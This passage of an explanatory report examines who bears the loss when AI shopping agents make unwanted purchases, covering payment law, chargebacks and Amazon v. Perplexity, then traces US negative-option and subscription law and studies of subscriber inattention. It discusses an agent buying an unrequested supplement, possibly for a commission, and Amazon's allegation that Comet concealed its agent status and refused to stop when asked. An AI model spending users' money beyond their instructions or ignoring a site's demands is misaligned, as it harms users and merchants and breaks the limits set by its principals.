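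Lawyers disagree about how clearly this covers AI. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm alert, says the law on disputes between users and their banks is largely settled, because anyone who lets another person or a program use their payment details is generally responsible for the resulting payments. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, treats it as an open question whether authorizing an AI agent counts as providing an access device.

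Goodwin's conclusion seems more likely to hold for an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong guess about what the user wants, because the user loses whether the user or the provider initiated the transfer. If the program is a mere tool, the user initiated the transfer, so it doesn't meet Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer. If the provider initiated it, the definition still excludes it because the user gave the provider access. A user has a better case if a criminal hijacks the agent, because Regulation E still protects consumers when someone obtains access through fraud or robbery.

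Some users also fail to meet the requirement that the consumer received no benefit. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a credit cardholder could not claim unauthorized use because he had received $25 a month for letting somebody else be a secondary user of the account. A dog owner would have a similar problem if the agent bought a supplement without permission and the dog had already eaten half of it.

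When a transfer really is unauthorized, the consumer's liability under Regulation E depends on how quickly they report it. It can be $50 if they report it within two days, up to $500 within 60 days, and unlimited after that. Commercial payments and wire transfers are instead governed by state law. As Goodwin explains, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold the customer even to an unauthorized order.

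### Who pays for the supplement

The owner's cheapest option is usually to ask the shop for a refund. Under an ordinary return policy, the owner pays $10 in postage and gets back the $35 without having to discuss the agent's authority. If the shop refuses, the owner can tell the card issuer that the agent wasn't allowed to buy the jar, but the issuer will probably answer that the owner gave the agent the card.

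Regulation Z also lets credit card holders dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. An owner who refuses the jar at once can argue that they never accepted it. That argument is unconvincing once they have opened the jar, and the shop will reply that it delivered exactly what was ordered. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, although card networks may offer some protection.

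If the owner wins, Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the issuer can pass the loss through the chargeback process to the merchant's bank, and so to the merchant, unless the merchant can produce enough evidence that the cardholder authorized the payment. That is difficult when the cardholder took no part in the checkout. Goodwin warns that a merchant with many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its ability to take cards, and expects some users who simply regret a purchase to dispute its acceptance or delivery.

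American Express promises in *The next generation of commerce* to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error if the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that no other credit card provider offered this. American Express's protection should help most when the error is obvious from the recorded intent. If the customer asked for dog food, for example, buying a supplement is a clearer error than buying a different brand of dog food.

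If the provider is legally the owner's agent, the owner can seek compensation from it for exceeding its authority. If a court decides that the owner isn't liable to the shop, the shop may be able to claim from the provider, because under section 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly guarantees that they have the power to do so. But the provider's terms may disclaim responsibility or require private arbitration. Participants in a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, because of the cost and because arbitration clauses often rule out class actions.

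| What the owner does | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Uses the supplement | The owner pays $35 |
| Returns it under the shop's policy | The owner pays $10 postage, and the shop pays for handling |
| Refuses it, disputes the credit card charge and wins | The shop |
| Disputes a debit card charge as unauthorized | The owner, who gave the agent access |
| Claims under the American Express promise | American Express, if the agent and purchase qualify |
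| Proves that the provider exceeded its authority | The provider, though the claim may cost more than $35 |

In practice the owner will most likely pay either the full charge, if they never notice it, or the postage to send the jar back.

Users and providers could have more substantial disputes over expensive purchases. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every preference the user entered but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The user could argue that any sensible person would have understood the ticket had to be usable. Since the payment statutes don't settle what the provider owes the user, a court would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

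### Amazon v. Perplexity

A merchant can also object to the agent itself, even when the user approved everything it did. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when asked. Yona reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Amazon cited the security of customer accounts, while Perplexity argued that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements.

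Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. The Act, a federal anti-hacking statute, imposes civil and criminal liability on anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization". On 9 March 2026 the district court found that Amazon was likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction. The court followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a rival social network had used Facebook with permission from Facebook's users. The Ninth Circuit had held that the rival also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook told it to stop. By the same reasoning, shoppers' consent couldn't replace Amazon's.

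The injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal and then vacated it on 4 August. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to navigate. The browser on the user's machine then communicates with Amazon. On these facts, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Power Ventures* didn't settle the question, because the court there had assumed that the defendant accessed Facebook and had mostly discussed authorization.

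The judges also considered the statute's criminal penalties. Courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favor of the accused, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could turn shoppers into accomplices. On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

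The ruling is narrow. The judges stated, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate users through its terms of service. They also left open a question about providers with more control over an agent, which could matter for Muse and Dots because both run on cloud computers.

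A shop decides who may use its website, and the user decides how to spend their own money, so an agent may have one permission without the other. If a user authorizes an agent to buy dog food from a shop that bans agents, the agent has actual authority to buy it, though the shop may close the user's account. A shop may also welcome an agent whose user has not allowed it to buy a supplement. The shop's rules on agents therefore don't determine who owes what for the joint supplement.

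Wu would simplify the access question by presuming that a provider whose agent carries out a user's task has the user's right to enter the site, wherever the agent's computer is. The platform could rebut the presumption by identifying a particular access that served the provider's own purposes, such as using a shopper's login to gather data for another product.

Wu gives three main reasons. The first comes from agency law, under which an account holder's rights extend to those acting for them, within the limits of the task. The second is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court treated access as a gate that is either up or down. A police sergeant entitled to search a licence plate database did not break the statute by searching it for a forbidden purpose. Wu argues that Amazon likewise objects to how authorized shoppers enter, since their passwords still work. The third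 is fair notice, because users shouldn't have to know where software runs to find out whether they are committing a crime.

Amazon raised the main objection in its petition for rehearing. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that the company argued the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman says that websites need to be able to fend off attacks and that Amazon had made its wishes clear, but that companies tend to claim too much control when the law gives it to them. Wu answers that companies can still use contracts, technical blocks and account closures without calling the software's provider a hacker.

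The presumption is harder to apply when nobody gave the agent a task. Wu asks whether the provider went beyond what was needed to carry out the user's "immediate command". An agent that logs in to buy a joint supplement because of a web search has no such command. It may be trying to help the owner or to earn the provider a commission, and the shop can't tell which. Wu concedes that platforms never see the user's instruction, but expects them to find enough evidence in their own server records and through litigation. That evidence might expose a provider that copies data on a large scale, but it would rarely show why an agent bought one jar of supplements.

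It would also be unsafe to extend the presumption of approval from access to payment. The owner risks little when an agent is given access on that presumption, but would have to pay for every mistaken purchase if approval were presumed there too.

### Who should bear the loss?

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, published a report warning that shopping agents were developing faster than consumer protections. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the report found customers enthusiastic but unsure who would protect them if an agent bought the wrong thing. The banks proposed disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, and more transparency about how agents decide. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*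 (2026), they also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for.

These measures would make disputes easier to settle, but they don't determine who pays. Disclosure might change the legal outcome in some cases, though, since a shop that knows it is dealing with an AI agent has more reason to question an odd order. Banks also have an interest in the result, because customers call them first when something goes wrong.

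The case for making users pay is that they chose the agent, wrote the instructions and can switch it off. This argument is reasonably strong when someone gives a vague instruction and dislikes a sensible interpretation of it. It is weak for the supplement, because the owner's instruction was clear enough and the owner had no control over how the agent interpreted the searches. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," as Wagman (2026) puts it in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

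Making merchants pay protects users at the expense of businesses that usually did nothing wrong. A shop can check whether a card is valid, but not whether its owner wanted a supplement. Large merchants can negotiate for the provider to cover such losses, as Goodwin notes, but smaller ones usually can't. If the losses grow, merchants may block agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers, also describes liability as unresolved.

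Card issuers can spread losses across many customers and demand better behavior from the agents they register, as American Express plans to do. But an issuer sees the payment, not the reasoning behind it, and would probably recover its costs through fees. The Consumer Bankers Association favors private network rules covering providers, merchants and banks because it thinks legislation is unlikely soon and may not be necessary. Such rules already give cardholders more protection than the statutes require. However, they cover only payments on those networks, and the association warns that agents may choose cheaper systems with weaker protections.

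The provider has the most control over whether the agent makes such purchases. Suppose a provider's agents make a million unprompted purchases a month, 5 percent of them unwanted, and each unwanted one costs the user $10. Users lose $500,000 a month. A better check would cost the provider 10 cents a purchase, or $100,000 a month, and prevent half the loss. A provider that has to compensate users will add the check, because spending $100,000 saves it $250,000 in compensation. Without that obligation, the provider might add the check only to protect its reputation, since the savings would go to users.

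A New York enforcement attorney argued in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has said more broadly that businesses using AI agents can't avoid responsibility when something goes wrong, as PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports. Neither statement gives a user the right to recover money spent on an unauthorized purchase.

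Provider liability has drawbacks too. Some users who merely regret a purchase will claim they never wanted it. In the same example, if 1 percent of the 950,000 purchases by satisfied users led to false claims for a $35 refund, the provider would pay out another $332,500 a month. Requiring users to return the goods would discourage many such claims, and keeping a record of what the user had asked for would help the provider contest them. The provider could also have the agent ask users before more purchases, which would reduce mistakes but make the agent less useful.

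A reasonable compromise would make the provider liable for purchases outside the subject of the user's instruction, and have users pay for purchases based on a sensible interpretation of what they asked for. The owner would then recover the cost of the supplement, but not of a different brand bought when the usual one was out of stock. A provider might limit refunds to purchases that users report within 30 days. But that would treat silence as consent, so users who never noticed the charge would pay for the jar as if they had wanted it.

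## How did the law come to limit silence as consent?

Sellers treated silence as consent long before online shopping. US lawmakers regulated one version of the practice at a time, and each new rule left room for another. The disputes were mostly about what a customer must have agreed to before a seller could charge them without asking again.

### Goods nobody ordered

In the simplest version, a company mailed someone a product they hadn't asked for and then sent a bill. Silence doesn't normally create a contract, so a recipient who didn't use the product usually owed nothing, though a court might treat using it as accepting the offer. But many people didn't know they owed nothing, and paying was often less trouble than answering a series of letters.

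In the Postal Reorganization Act of 1970, Congress made it an unfair trade practice to mail goods without the recipient's "prior expressed request or consent", except for marked free samples and items that charities send when asking for donations. Recipients may keep, use or throw away the goods without paying, and the sender may not bill them. Because consent must be "expressed", a seller can't rely on a guess about what a customer wants, even a correct one. If a company correctly predicts that a customer would love a scarf and mails it with an invoice, the customer may keep the scarf without paying.

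Britain was more cautious at first. Under the Unsolicited Goods and Services Act 1971, recipients could treat unsolicited goods as a gift only if the sender failed to collect them within six months, or within 30 days of a written notice. Regulations removed the wait in 2000. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, consumers don't have to pay for goods, services or digital content that a trader supplies without being asked, and their failure to respond "shall not constitute consent". The directive also lets customers get their money back for extras, such as insurance added to a plane ticket, if the trader inferred agreement from a box it had ticked in advance.

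These laws work well when the customer has agreed to nothing, but a seller could avoid them by getting the customer to agree to something first.

### Book clubs and the 1973 rule

Book clubs openly treated silence as consent. A new member agreed to receive regular announcements of the next selection, and the club then sent each book and charged for it unless the member declined. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, calls this a prenotification plan.

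The FTC found that some of these sellers were acting unfairly or deceptively, and in 1973 it issued a rule, still in force, that let clubs keep treating silence as consent only under certain conditions. According to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a club must disclose seven terms before anyone joins, including how to decline a selection, any minimum number of purchases and the right to cancel. Members must have at least ten days to decline each selection. If a club gives them less time, it must credit them for a returned book and pay the postage. Clubs must also act promptly on written cancellations from members who have bought the minimum.

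The law has a good reason to treat a book club member differently from someone who receives an unrequested scarf, because the member has agreed to a procedure in which silence has a known meaning. But ten days is enough time to refuse a book only for members who open their mail. A member who goes abroad for two weeks can come home to a book they never had a chance to refuse.

The larger problem was that the rule covered only prenotification plans for goods. It did not apply to three other kinds of negative option:

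- In a continuity plan, such as bottled water delivery, the customer agrees to regular shipments until they cancel.
- In an automatic renewal, a subscription for a fixed term starts again when it expires.
- In a free trial that converts, the seller starts charging when the trial ends.

All three can give the customer less warning than a book club does. A club member gets a notice before each book, but a magazine subscriber might hear nothing until the charge appears. Most sellers now use these other forms. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that the 1973 rule applied to only 25 sellers.

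### Sellers who already had the card number

By the 1990s some telemarketers could charge customers without asking for a card number, because another company had already supplied it. For example, someone who phoned to order kitchen knives might be offered a free 30-day trial of a discount club at the end of the call. The customer might say "all right, send me the details" and forget about it. A month later the club would start charging the card, using the number it had obtained from the knife seller.

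When customers read out a card number, they give the seller a way to collect the money and show that they know they are buying something. A seller that already has the number can charge them without that evidence.

In 2003, the FTC amended its Telemarketing Sales Rule to require telemarketers to get a customer's express informed consent before charging them. If the telemarketer already has the customer's account details and is offering a free trial that becomes a paid plan, the customer has to state at least the last four digits of the account number and expressly agree to the charge, and the telemarketer has to record the whole call. For other sales where the telemarketer already has the account details, it has to identify the account clearly and get the customer's express agreement to charge it. The rule also bars companies from trading in unencrypted account numbers for telemarketing.

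Having the customer recite four digits makes it much harder for the seller to pass off a vague "all right" as a purchase, even though the seller already knows the digits. The recording lets somebody else check what the customer said.

Some sellers used remotely created checks, which the seller produces and draws on the customer's bank account without the customer's signature. In one case, the FTC alleged that a group selling bogus travel and buyers' clubs had caused more than $171 million in unauthorized charges, partly with such checks. The FTC banned these checks in telemarketing in 2015. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, sellers also need written authorization for recurring charges to a debit card or bank account.

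The Telemarketing Sales Rule applies only to sales by phone, however, and similar offers had meanwhile spread to websites.

### ROSCA

Online, the practice became known as data pass. A shopper who had just bought flowers or cinema tickets saw an offer, perhaps for $10 off the next purchase. Clicking on it enrolled the shopper in another company's membership club, and the shop gave that company the shopper's card details in return for payment. In 2009, a Senate committee investigated three of the companies behind such clubs and found that these methods had cost consumers more than $1.4 billion.

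Congress responded with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). A shop may no longer pass billing information to another seller that makes an offer during or just after the shop's sale. The second seller must describe the offer and its cost, and make clear that the two businesses are separate. It must then get the customer's full account number, name, address and contact details, and have the customer take a further step to show consent, such as clicking a confirmation button.

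ROSCA also imposes three duties on anyone who sells online through a negative option. The seller must:

1. clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information
2. obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging them
3. provide simple mechanisms for stopping recurring charges.

The order matters in the first duty because people who have typed in a card number have more or less decided to buy and may not read carefully after that. A seller that reveals the renewal terms on the final screen has therefore told the customer too late, even if the terms are easy to read.

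Congress treated a violation of ROSCA like a violation of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties as well as refunds. This power became more valuable in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not recover money for consumers under another part of the FTC Act, which it had long used for that purpose.

ROSCA left at least three gaps. It doesn't apply offline, so it doesn't protect someone who joins a gym at the front desk. It doesn't define "simple", which makes borderline cases hard to prove, as the FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024) points out. And its ban on data pass doesn't stop a shop from keeping its own customers' card details and using them to sell something else.

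### What one password approved

App stores kept their customers' card details in this way. Many children's games were free to download but sold virtual items at prices from 99 cents to $99.99. In a 2014 case against Apple, the FTC alleged that after a parent typed in a password to approve one purchase, the child could buy anything else for the next 15 minutes without a password. Apple didn't tell parents about this window. Sometimes the password screen didn't explain that entering the password would complete a purchase.

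One parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*. At the highest price, that would take only 26 purchases. Apple received at least tens of thousands of complaints about children's unauthorized purchases.

In these cases, unlike ordinary subscription cases, a child pressed a button for each item. But the child wasn't the account holder, and Apple treated one act by the parent as permission for the purchases that followed. The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. Parents couldn't reasonably avoid these charges because they didn't know the purchase window was open.

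The FTC majority objected to Apple's failure to disclose the window, not to the window itself. Apple agreed to provide full refunds of at least $32.5 million and to obtain express informed consent. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces $32.5M Settlement with Apple Inc*, consent to a single charge requires telling the customer what the charge is for, the exact amount and the account that will pay. Apple could keep its window by obtaining consent to future charges, but it had to explain the scope of that consent, including how long it would last, and let customers withdraw it at any time.

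One commissioner, Joshua Wright, dissented. He objected that Apple's billing practices had affected only a "miniscule percentage" of its customers, according to Ad Law Access' *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* (2014). This is a serious objection, because a company with millions of customers will get thousands of complaints about almost anything, and extra screens slow everyone down.

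Wright's objection is a fairly good argument against banning the window, but a poor one against disclosing it. Suppose 1,000 parents each approve ten purchases in one sitting, and the undisclosed window costs one of them $100. Parents would spend about 83 minutes in total reading a five-second notice shown once to each of them. If the notice prevents the loss, it is worth showing as long as people value their time at less than $72 an hour. Banning the window would make each parent type the password nine more times. At five seconds a time, that adds up to 12.5 hours, which is worthwhile only if people value their time at less than $8 an hour.

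Google had started with even less protection. When it introduced in-app charges in 2011, it required no password, the FTC alleged. It later added one, but didn't tell users that entering it allowed further charges without a password for 30 minutes. The pop-up asking for the password also gave no information about the charge, according to the FTC, which said Google employees called the resulting complaints "friendly fraud" and "family fraud". Google settled in September 2014 and agreed to refund at least $19 million, Inside Privacy's *Google to Refund Consumers at Least $19 Million to Settle FTC Complaint* reports.

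Amazon refused to settle, so the FTC sued in July 2014. Amazon had also launched in-app purchases in 2011 without requiring a password. In 2012 it began to require one for single charges above $20, but not for smaller charges, however many there were. From early 2013 it asked for a password more often, but entering it could also allow further purchases without a password for between 15 minutes and an hour, which Amazon did not disclose.

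In April 2016 a federal court in Seattle held that Amazon had billed account holders unfairly. Amazon argued that it refunded customers who complained. The court answered that some customers never learned about the charges, and that the time others spent getting a refund was a further injury. It refused the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum and instead ordered Amazon to offer refunds to the affected customers. Both sides dropped their appeals in 2017, and more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds.

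| Company | Undisclosed window after one password | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 15 minutes | At least $32.5 million |
| Google | 30 minutes | At least $19 million |
| Amazon | 15 minutes to an hour | More than $70 million in eligible charges |

Neither the FTC nor the court decided that 15 minutes was short enough or an hour too long. A single consent can cover later purchases if the person giving it knows what it covers. But a parent can't tell from the length of a window how much a child could spend in it. A child who buys a $99.99 item every minute for 15 minutes spends about $1,500. A spending limit would have protected families better than a shorter window, but the Apple settlement didn't require one.

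### Amazon Prime

The FTC brought a much larger case in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people in its Prime membership without their consent and made it hard for them to leave. At checkout, a prominent button offering free delivery also started a Prime membership, and the option to decline was harder to find. Amazon's staff called the online cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the complaint, members had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel.

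On 17 September 2025 the court ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by taking billing information before disclosing the terms of Prime. Amazon settled eight days later for $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each. It also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as joining.

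Some Prime members received refunds of up to $51 without applying because they had joined through one of the disputed screens and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. In effect, the settlement treated their inactivity as evidence that they had not meant to join, while Amazon had treated it as agreement to keep paying. Neither inference is certain, because a person may value a membership they rarely use. But a mistaken refund costs Amazon at most $51 once, whereas a mistaken membership costs the customer money every month.

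### The click-to-cancel rule

Cases such as the one against Amazon are slow, and each binds only the company involved. In October 2024 the FTC therefore expanded its 1973 rule to cover every kind of negative option, whether a customer signed up online, by phone, by mail or in person. The new version, known as the click-to-cancel rule, barred sellers from misrepresenting any material fact and required them to disclose the important terms before taking billing information. Sellers also had to get consent to the negative option separately from the rest of the sale. A box next to the renewal terms that the customer had to tick would usually be enough. Cancelling had to be at least as easy as signing up.

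The FTC dropped two earlier proposals but planned to seek more comments on both. One would have required sellers to remind customers of the negative option every year. The other would have barred sellers from presenting offers to stay, known as "saves", unless the customer agreed to hear them.

The rule never took full effect. The FTC Act requires a preliminary analysis of a proposed rule's costs, benefits and alternatives if the rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC expected a smaller effect and skipped the analysis, but the judge who presided over the rule's public hearings found that the effect would reach that threshold. The agency had estimated that about 106,000 businesses used negative options, so an average cost of $943 each would reach it.

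The FTC published a full analysis with the final rule, too late for businesses to comment on it. On 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with the main provisions, the Eighth Circuit appeals court vacated the whole rule. Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026), a client alert from the law firm that represented the industry challengers, explains that publishing the analysis later couldn't fix the procedural defect. The court objected to the FTC's procedure and did not hold that easy cancellation was too much to require of businesses.

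Critics also objected to the rule's substance. *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, argues that the rule would have greatly enlarged the FTC's power to seek penalties, because it covered misrepresentations unrelated to the negative option. A company that exaggerated how well its razors shave, for example, could have faced penalties under a subscription rule just because it sold them by subscription. A narrower rule could avoid this problem and keep the other three requirements.

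When the court vacated the 2024 rule, the 1973 rule came back into force. In March 2026 the FTC started over, asking the public whether it should revive parts of the 2024 rule, write something new or rely on educating consumers and businesses. It also asked for evidence on costs and on "saves", which are companies' attempts to keep customers who try to cancel. Saves can get customers a lower price but can also make leaving harder. Comments closed on 13 April, and by early December the FTC had apparently not proposed a new rule.

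Complaints to the FTC about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Subscriptions may have become more common, and publicity about the rule may have prompted more people to complain, so the increase doesn't prove that sellers behaved worse. But the increase gives little support to the agency's hope in 2014 that ROSCA and the Telemarketing Sales Rule might be enough.

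In the meantime, the FTC continues to use ROSCA. On 2 October 2026 it joined Utah and Nevada in suing an online seller of contact lenses, according to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026). They allege that the seller charged hidden fees and didn't adequately disclose how to cancel its AutoRefill subscription. Contact lens wearers need new lenses regularly, so many customers probably want automatic refills, but ROSCA still requires the seller to provide a simple way to stop them.

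### State and city laws

States have done more than the federal government to protect customers who sign up for a subscription and then forget it. According to Gibson Dunn, California, Colorado, Minnesota and New York have all strengthened their requirements on disclosure, reminders and cancellation. Connecticut's new protections were in force by July 2026 (Lockhart, 2026, *'Click to cancel' rule now protects CT consumers from auto-renewal*). Kelley Drye's *Summer 2026 Autorenewal Roundup* (2026) adds Louisiana to what it calls a growing patchwork. A national seller has to adapt its process to each state or design one that meets the strictest requirements.

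New York City's rule took effect on 1 October 2026. Before a seller asks for consent or billing information, it must state the price, how often it charges, the cancellation deadline and how to cancel, and these terms must appear close to the request for consent (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Click to Cancel Rule*, 2026). Customers must be able to cancel as easily as they signed up, and through the same medium. If a seller ships goods under a subscription without the customer's affirmative consent, the customer can keep them as a gift, much as under the federal law of 1970.

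The rule also requires notices at three points:

| Event | When the seller must notify the customer |
|---|---|
| A subscription with a first term of a year or more renews for six months or more | 15 to 45 days before the cancellation deadline |
| A free gift or trial of more than a month is about to become a paid subscription | 3 to 21 days before the cancellation deadline |
| The price or another important term changes | 5 business days to 30 days before the change |

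The limits apply to notices sent too early as well as too late, because someone who hears in January about a December renewal will probably have forgotten it by then.

The renewal notice requirement doesn't cover monthly subscriptions. A $240 annual plan requires a notice every year, but a $20 monthly plan, which costs the same over a year, can run for ten years without one if its terms don't change. The exemption makes some sense because a monthly customer sees twelve charges a year and risks only $20 at a time, but small charges are also easier to miss. A dog food subscription that renewed every month would be exempt.

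The refunds are limited too, because a seller that breaks the rule owes only what it charged after the customer first tried to cancel. Suppose someone never properly agreed to a $15 monthly subscription, notices it after ten months, and spends two more trying to cancel. They get back $30 of the $180 they paid. Civil penalties start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third violation. Those amounts would matter to a small gym but hardly to a streaming company, unless the city brought many cases.

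Businesses told the city that state law was sufficient and that a local rule would cause confusion. The department replied that its rule was consistent with state law except on penalties, refunds and the ways to cancel. Inside Privacy's *New York City Adopts Click to Cancel Rule* (2026) also describes the two as largely the same. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that supported the rule, estimated that it would save the city's adults up to $162.5 million and at least 600,000 hours a year.

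### The case for automatic renewal

Regulators accept that negative options can be useful. Sellers get steadier revenue, keep more customers and can plan ahead. Customers can try products cheaply, spend less effort on repeat purchases and avoid interruptions. The FTC acknowledged "substantial benefits for sellers and consumers" in the document that introduced the click-to-cancel rule. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) reports that the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, Christopher Mufarrige, again mentioned lower transaction costs and uninterrupted service in March 2026.

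The strength of this case depends on the product. Suppose 95 of 100 subscribers want to continue. If the seller must get their consent before each renewal, perhaps ten of the 95 forget to answer and lose something they wanted. If renewal is automatic, perhaps four of the other five forget to cancel and waste $20 each. For blood pressure tablets, ten missed deliveries are clearly worse than $80 wasted. For a magazine, readers who miss an issue can subscribe again, so the wasted money may matter more.

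The seller's benefits are harder to interpret. Predictable revenue comes partly from satisfied customers and partly from people who have forgotten they are paying, and a company's accounts show both as income. A seller that earns much of its revenue from forgetful customers has a good reason to resist reminders, even if it argues to regulators on grounds of convenience.

### Disclosure, a separate yes, reminders and an easy exit

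The same four requirements recur in these laws, although few of the laws contain all of them.

| Rule | Disclosure | Consent | Reminders | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 rule | Seven terms before joining | Membership, then silence | Notice before each selection | Written cancellation after any minimum purchase |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule | Charges, dates and how to avoid them | Express agreement, with extra proof if the seller already has the card | None | Seller must explain the steps |
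| ROSCA | All material terms before taking billing information | Express informed consent | None | "Simple mechanisms" |
| Apple settlement | Details of a charge, or the scope of future charges | Express informed consent | None | Withdrawal at any time |
| Click-to-cancel rule (vacated) | Important terms before taking billing information | Separate yes to the negative option | None | As easy as signing up |
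| New York City rule | Important terms close to the request for consent | Affirmative consent | Some renewals, trials and changes | As easy as signing up, through the same medium |

Disclosure and consent protect people when they sign up, so they are most useful against deception. Requiring separate consent to renewal also makes disclosure more effective. A shopper can press "buy" without reading the renewal terms, but is more likely to notice them if they must tick a box about renewal before buying. If every purchase involves several boxes, though, shoppers can start ticking them automatically.

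Someone may understand a subscription when they sign up in January and no longer want it in June. Easy cancellation helps only if they remember they are still paying. A reminder can help people who have forgotten, but federal regulators largely stopped requiring one after the book-club rule of 1973, and in 2024 the FTC dropped its proposal for an annual notice. How much money people lose without reminders depends on how many forget, which economists have since measured.

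## What happens when people are asked too rarely, or too often?

When a bank replaces an expired or lost payment card, automatic payments usually stop until the cardholder gives each merchant the new details. Doing nothing then ends a subscription instead of continuing it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used these moments, when subscribers have to consent again, to estimate how much sellers earn from people who no longer want what they are paying for.

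### When the card runs out

The researchers used records from a large US card network for 2017 to 2021. They picked ten big subscription services selling things like entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, which they had agreed not to name. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions paid with cards that needed replacing 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

In an ordinary month, about 2 of every 100 original subscribers left. In each of the two months around a card replacement, about 8 did. So over those two months, a replacement led to roughly 12 extra departures per 100 subscribers.

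Some of these people might have moved the subscription to another card, where the researchers couldn't see it. But spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its old level, which suggests that most people went back to using the same account.

It is harder to rule out that some people wanted to continue but forgot to enter the new card number. They would notice that evening if a film service stopped working, but might not notice for weeks if an alarm company stopped monitoring their home. About 20 percent of accounts that stopped paying a service for at least two months came back to it during the study. On the other hand, some merchants can get new card details automatically, so their customers may never have faced a choice. When Einav and colleagues allowed for this, their estimates of what sellers gain went up.

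To turn the departures into money, they built a model in which the value of a service to each subscriber drifts over time. A subscriber who is paying attention cancels once the service is worth less than its price, but in any given month the subscriber may not be paying attention. The model fitted the data best when the chance of paying attention averaged 18 percent a month, which means that people reconsider a subscription about twice a year. Three of the ten services show how much the results varied:

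| Service | Chance of paying attention in a month | Average months subscribed | Average months with full attention | Extra revenue from inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| A | 11% | 37.0 | 13.7 | 110% |
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |

The figures in months apply to subscribers who would eventually cancel if they were paying attention. Across the ten services, subscribers' inattention raised revenue by an average of 87 percent.

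A second model, in which people consider their subscriptions every month but put off cancelling because it takes effort, fits the data about as well. Under this model, the extra revenue averages 120 percent. The card records can't show which model is right, so it's unclear whether reminders or easier cancellation would help more. Einav and colleagues think forgetting probably matters more, citing a survey in which nearly 90 percent of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

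In another simulation, requiring subscribers to choose actively every six months removed 45 percent of the extra revenue in the first model and 48 percent in the second. Asking every month would remove all of it but require six times as many questions.

### Paying for an empty gym

Gym records show more directly that someone has stopped using a subscription, because they include the date of the last visit. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs around 2000. Members on a full-price monthly contract waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit to cancel, at a cost of $187. One in five waited at least four months.

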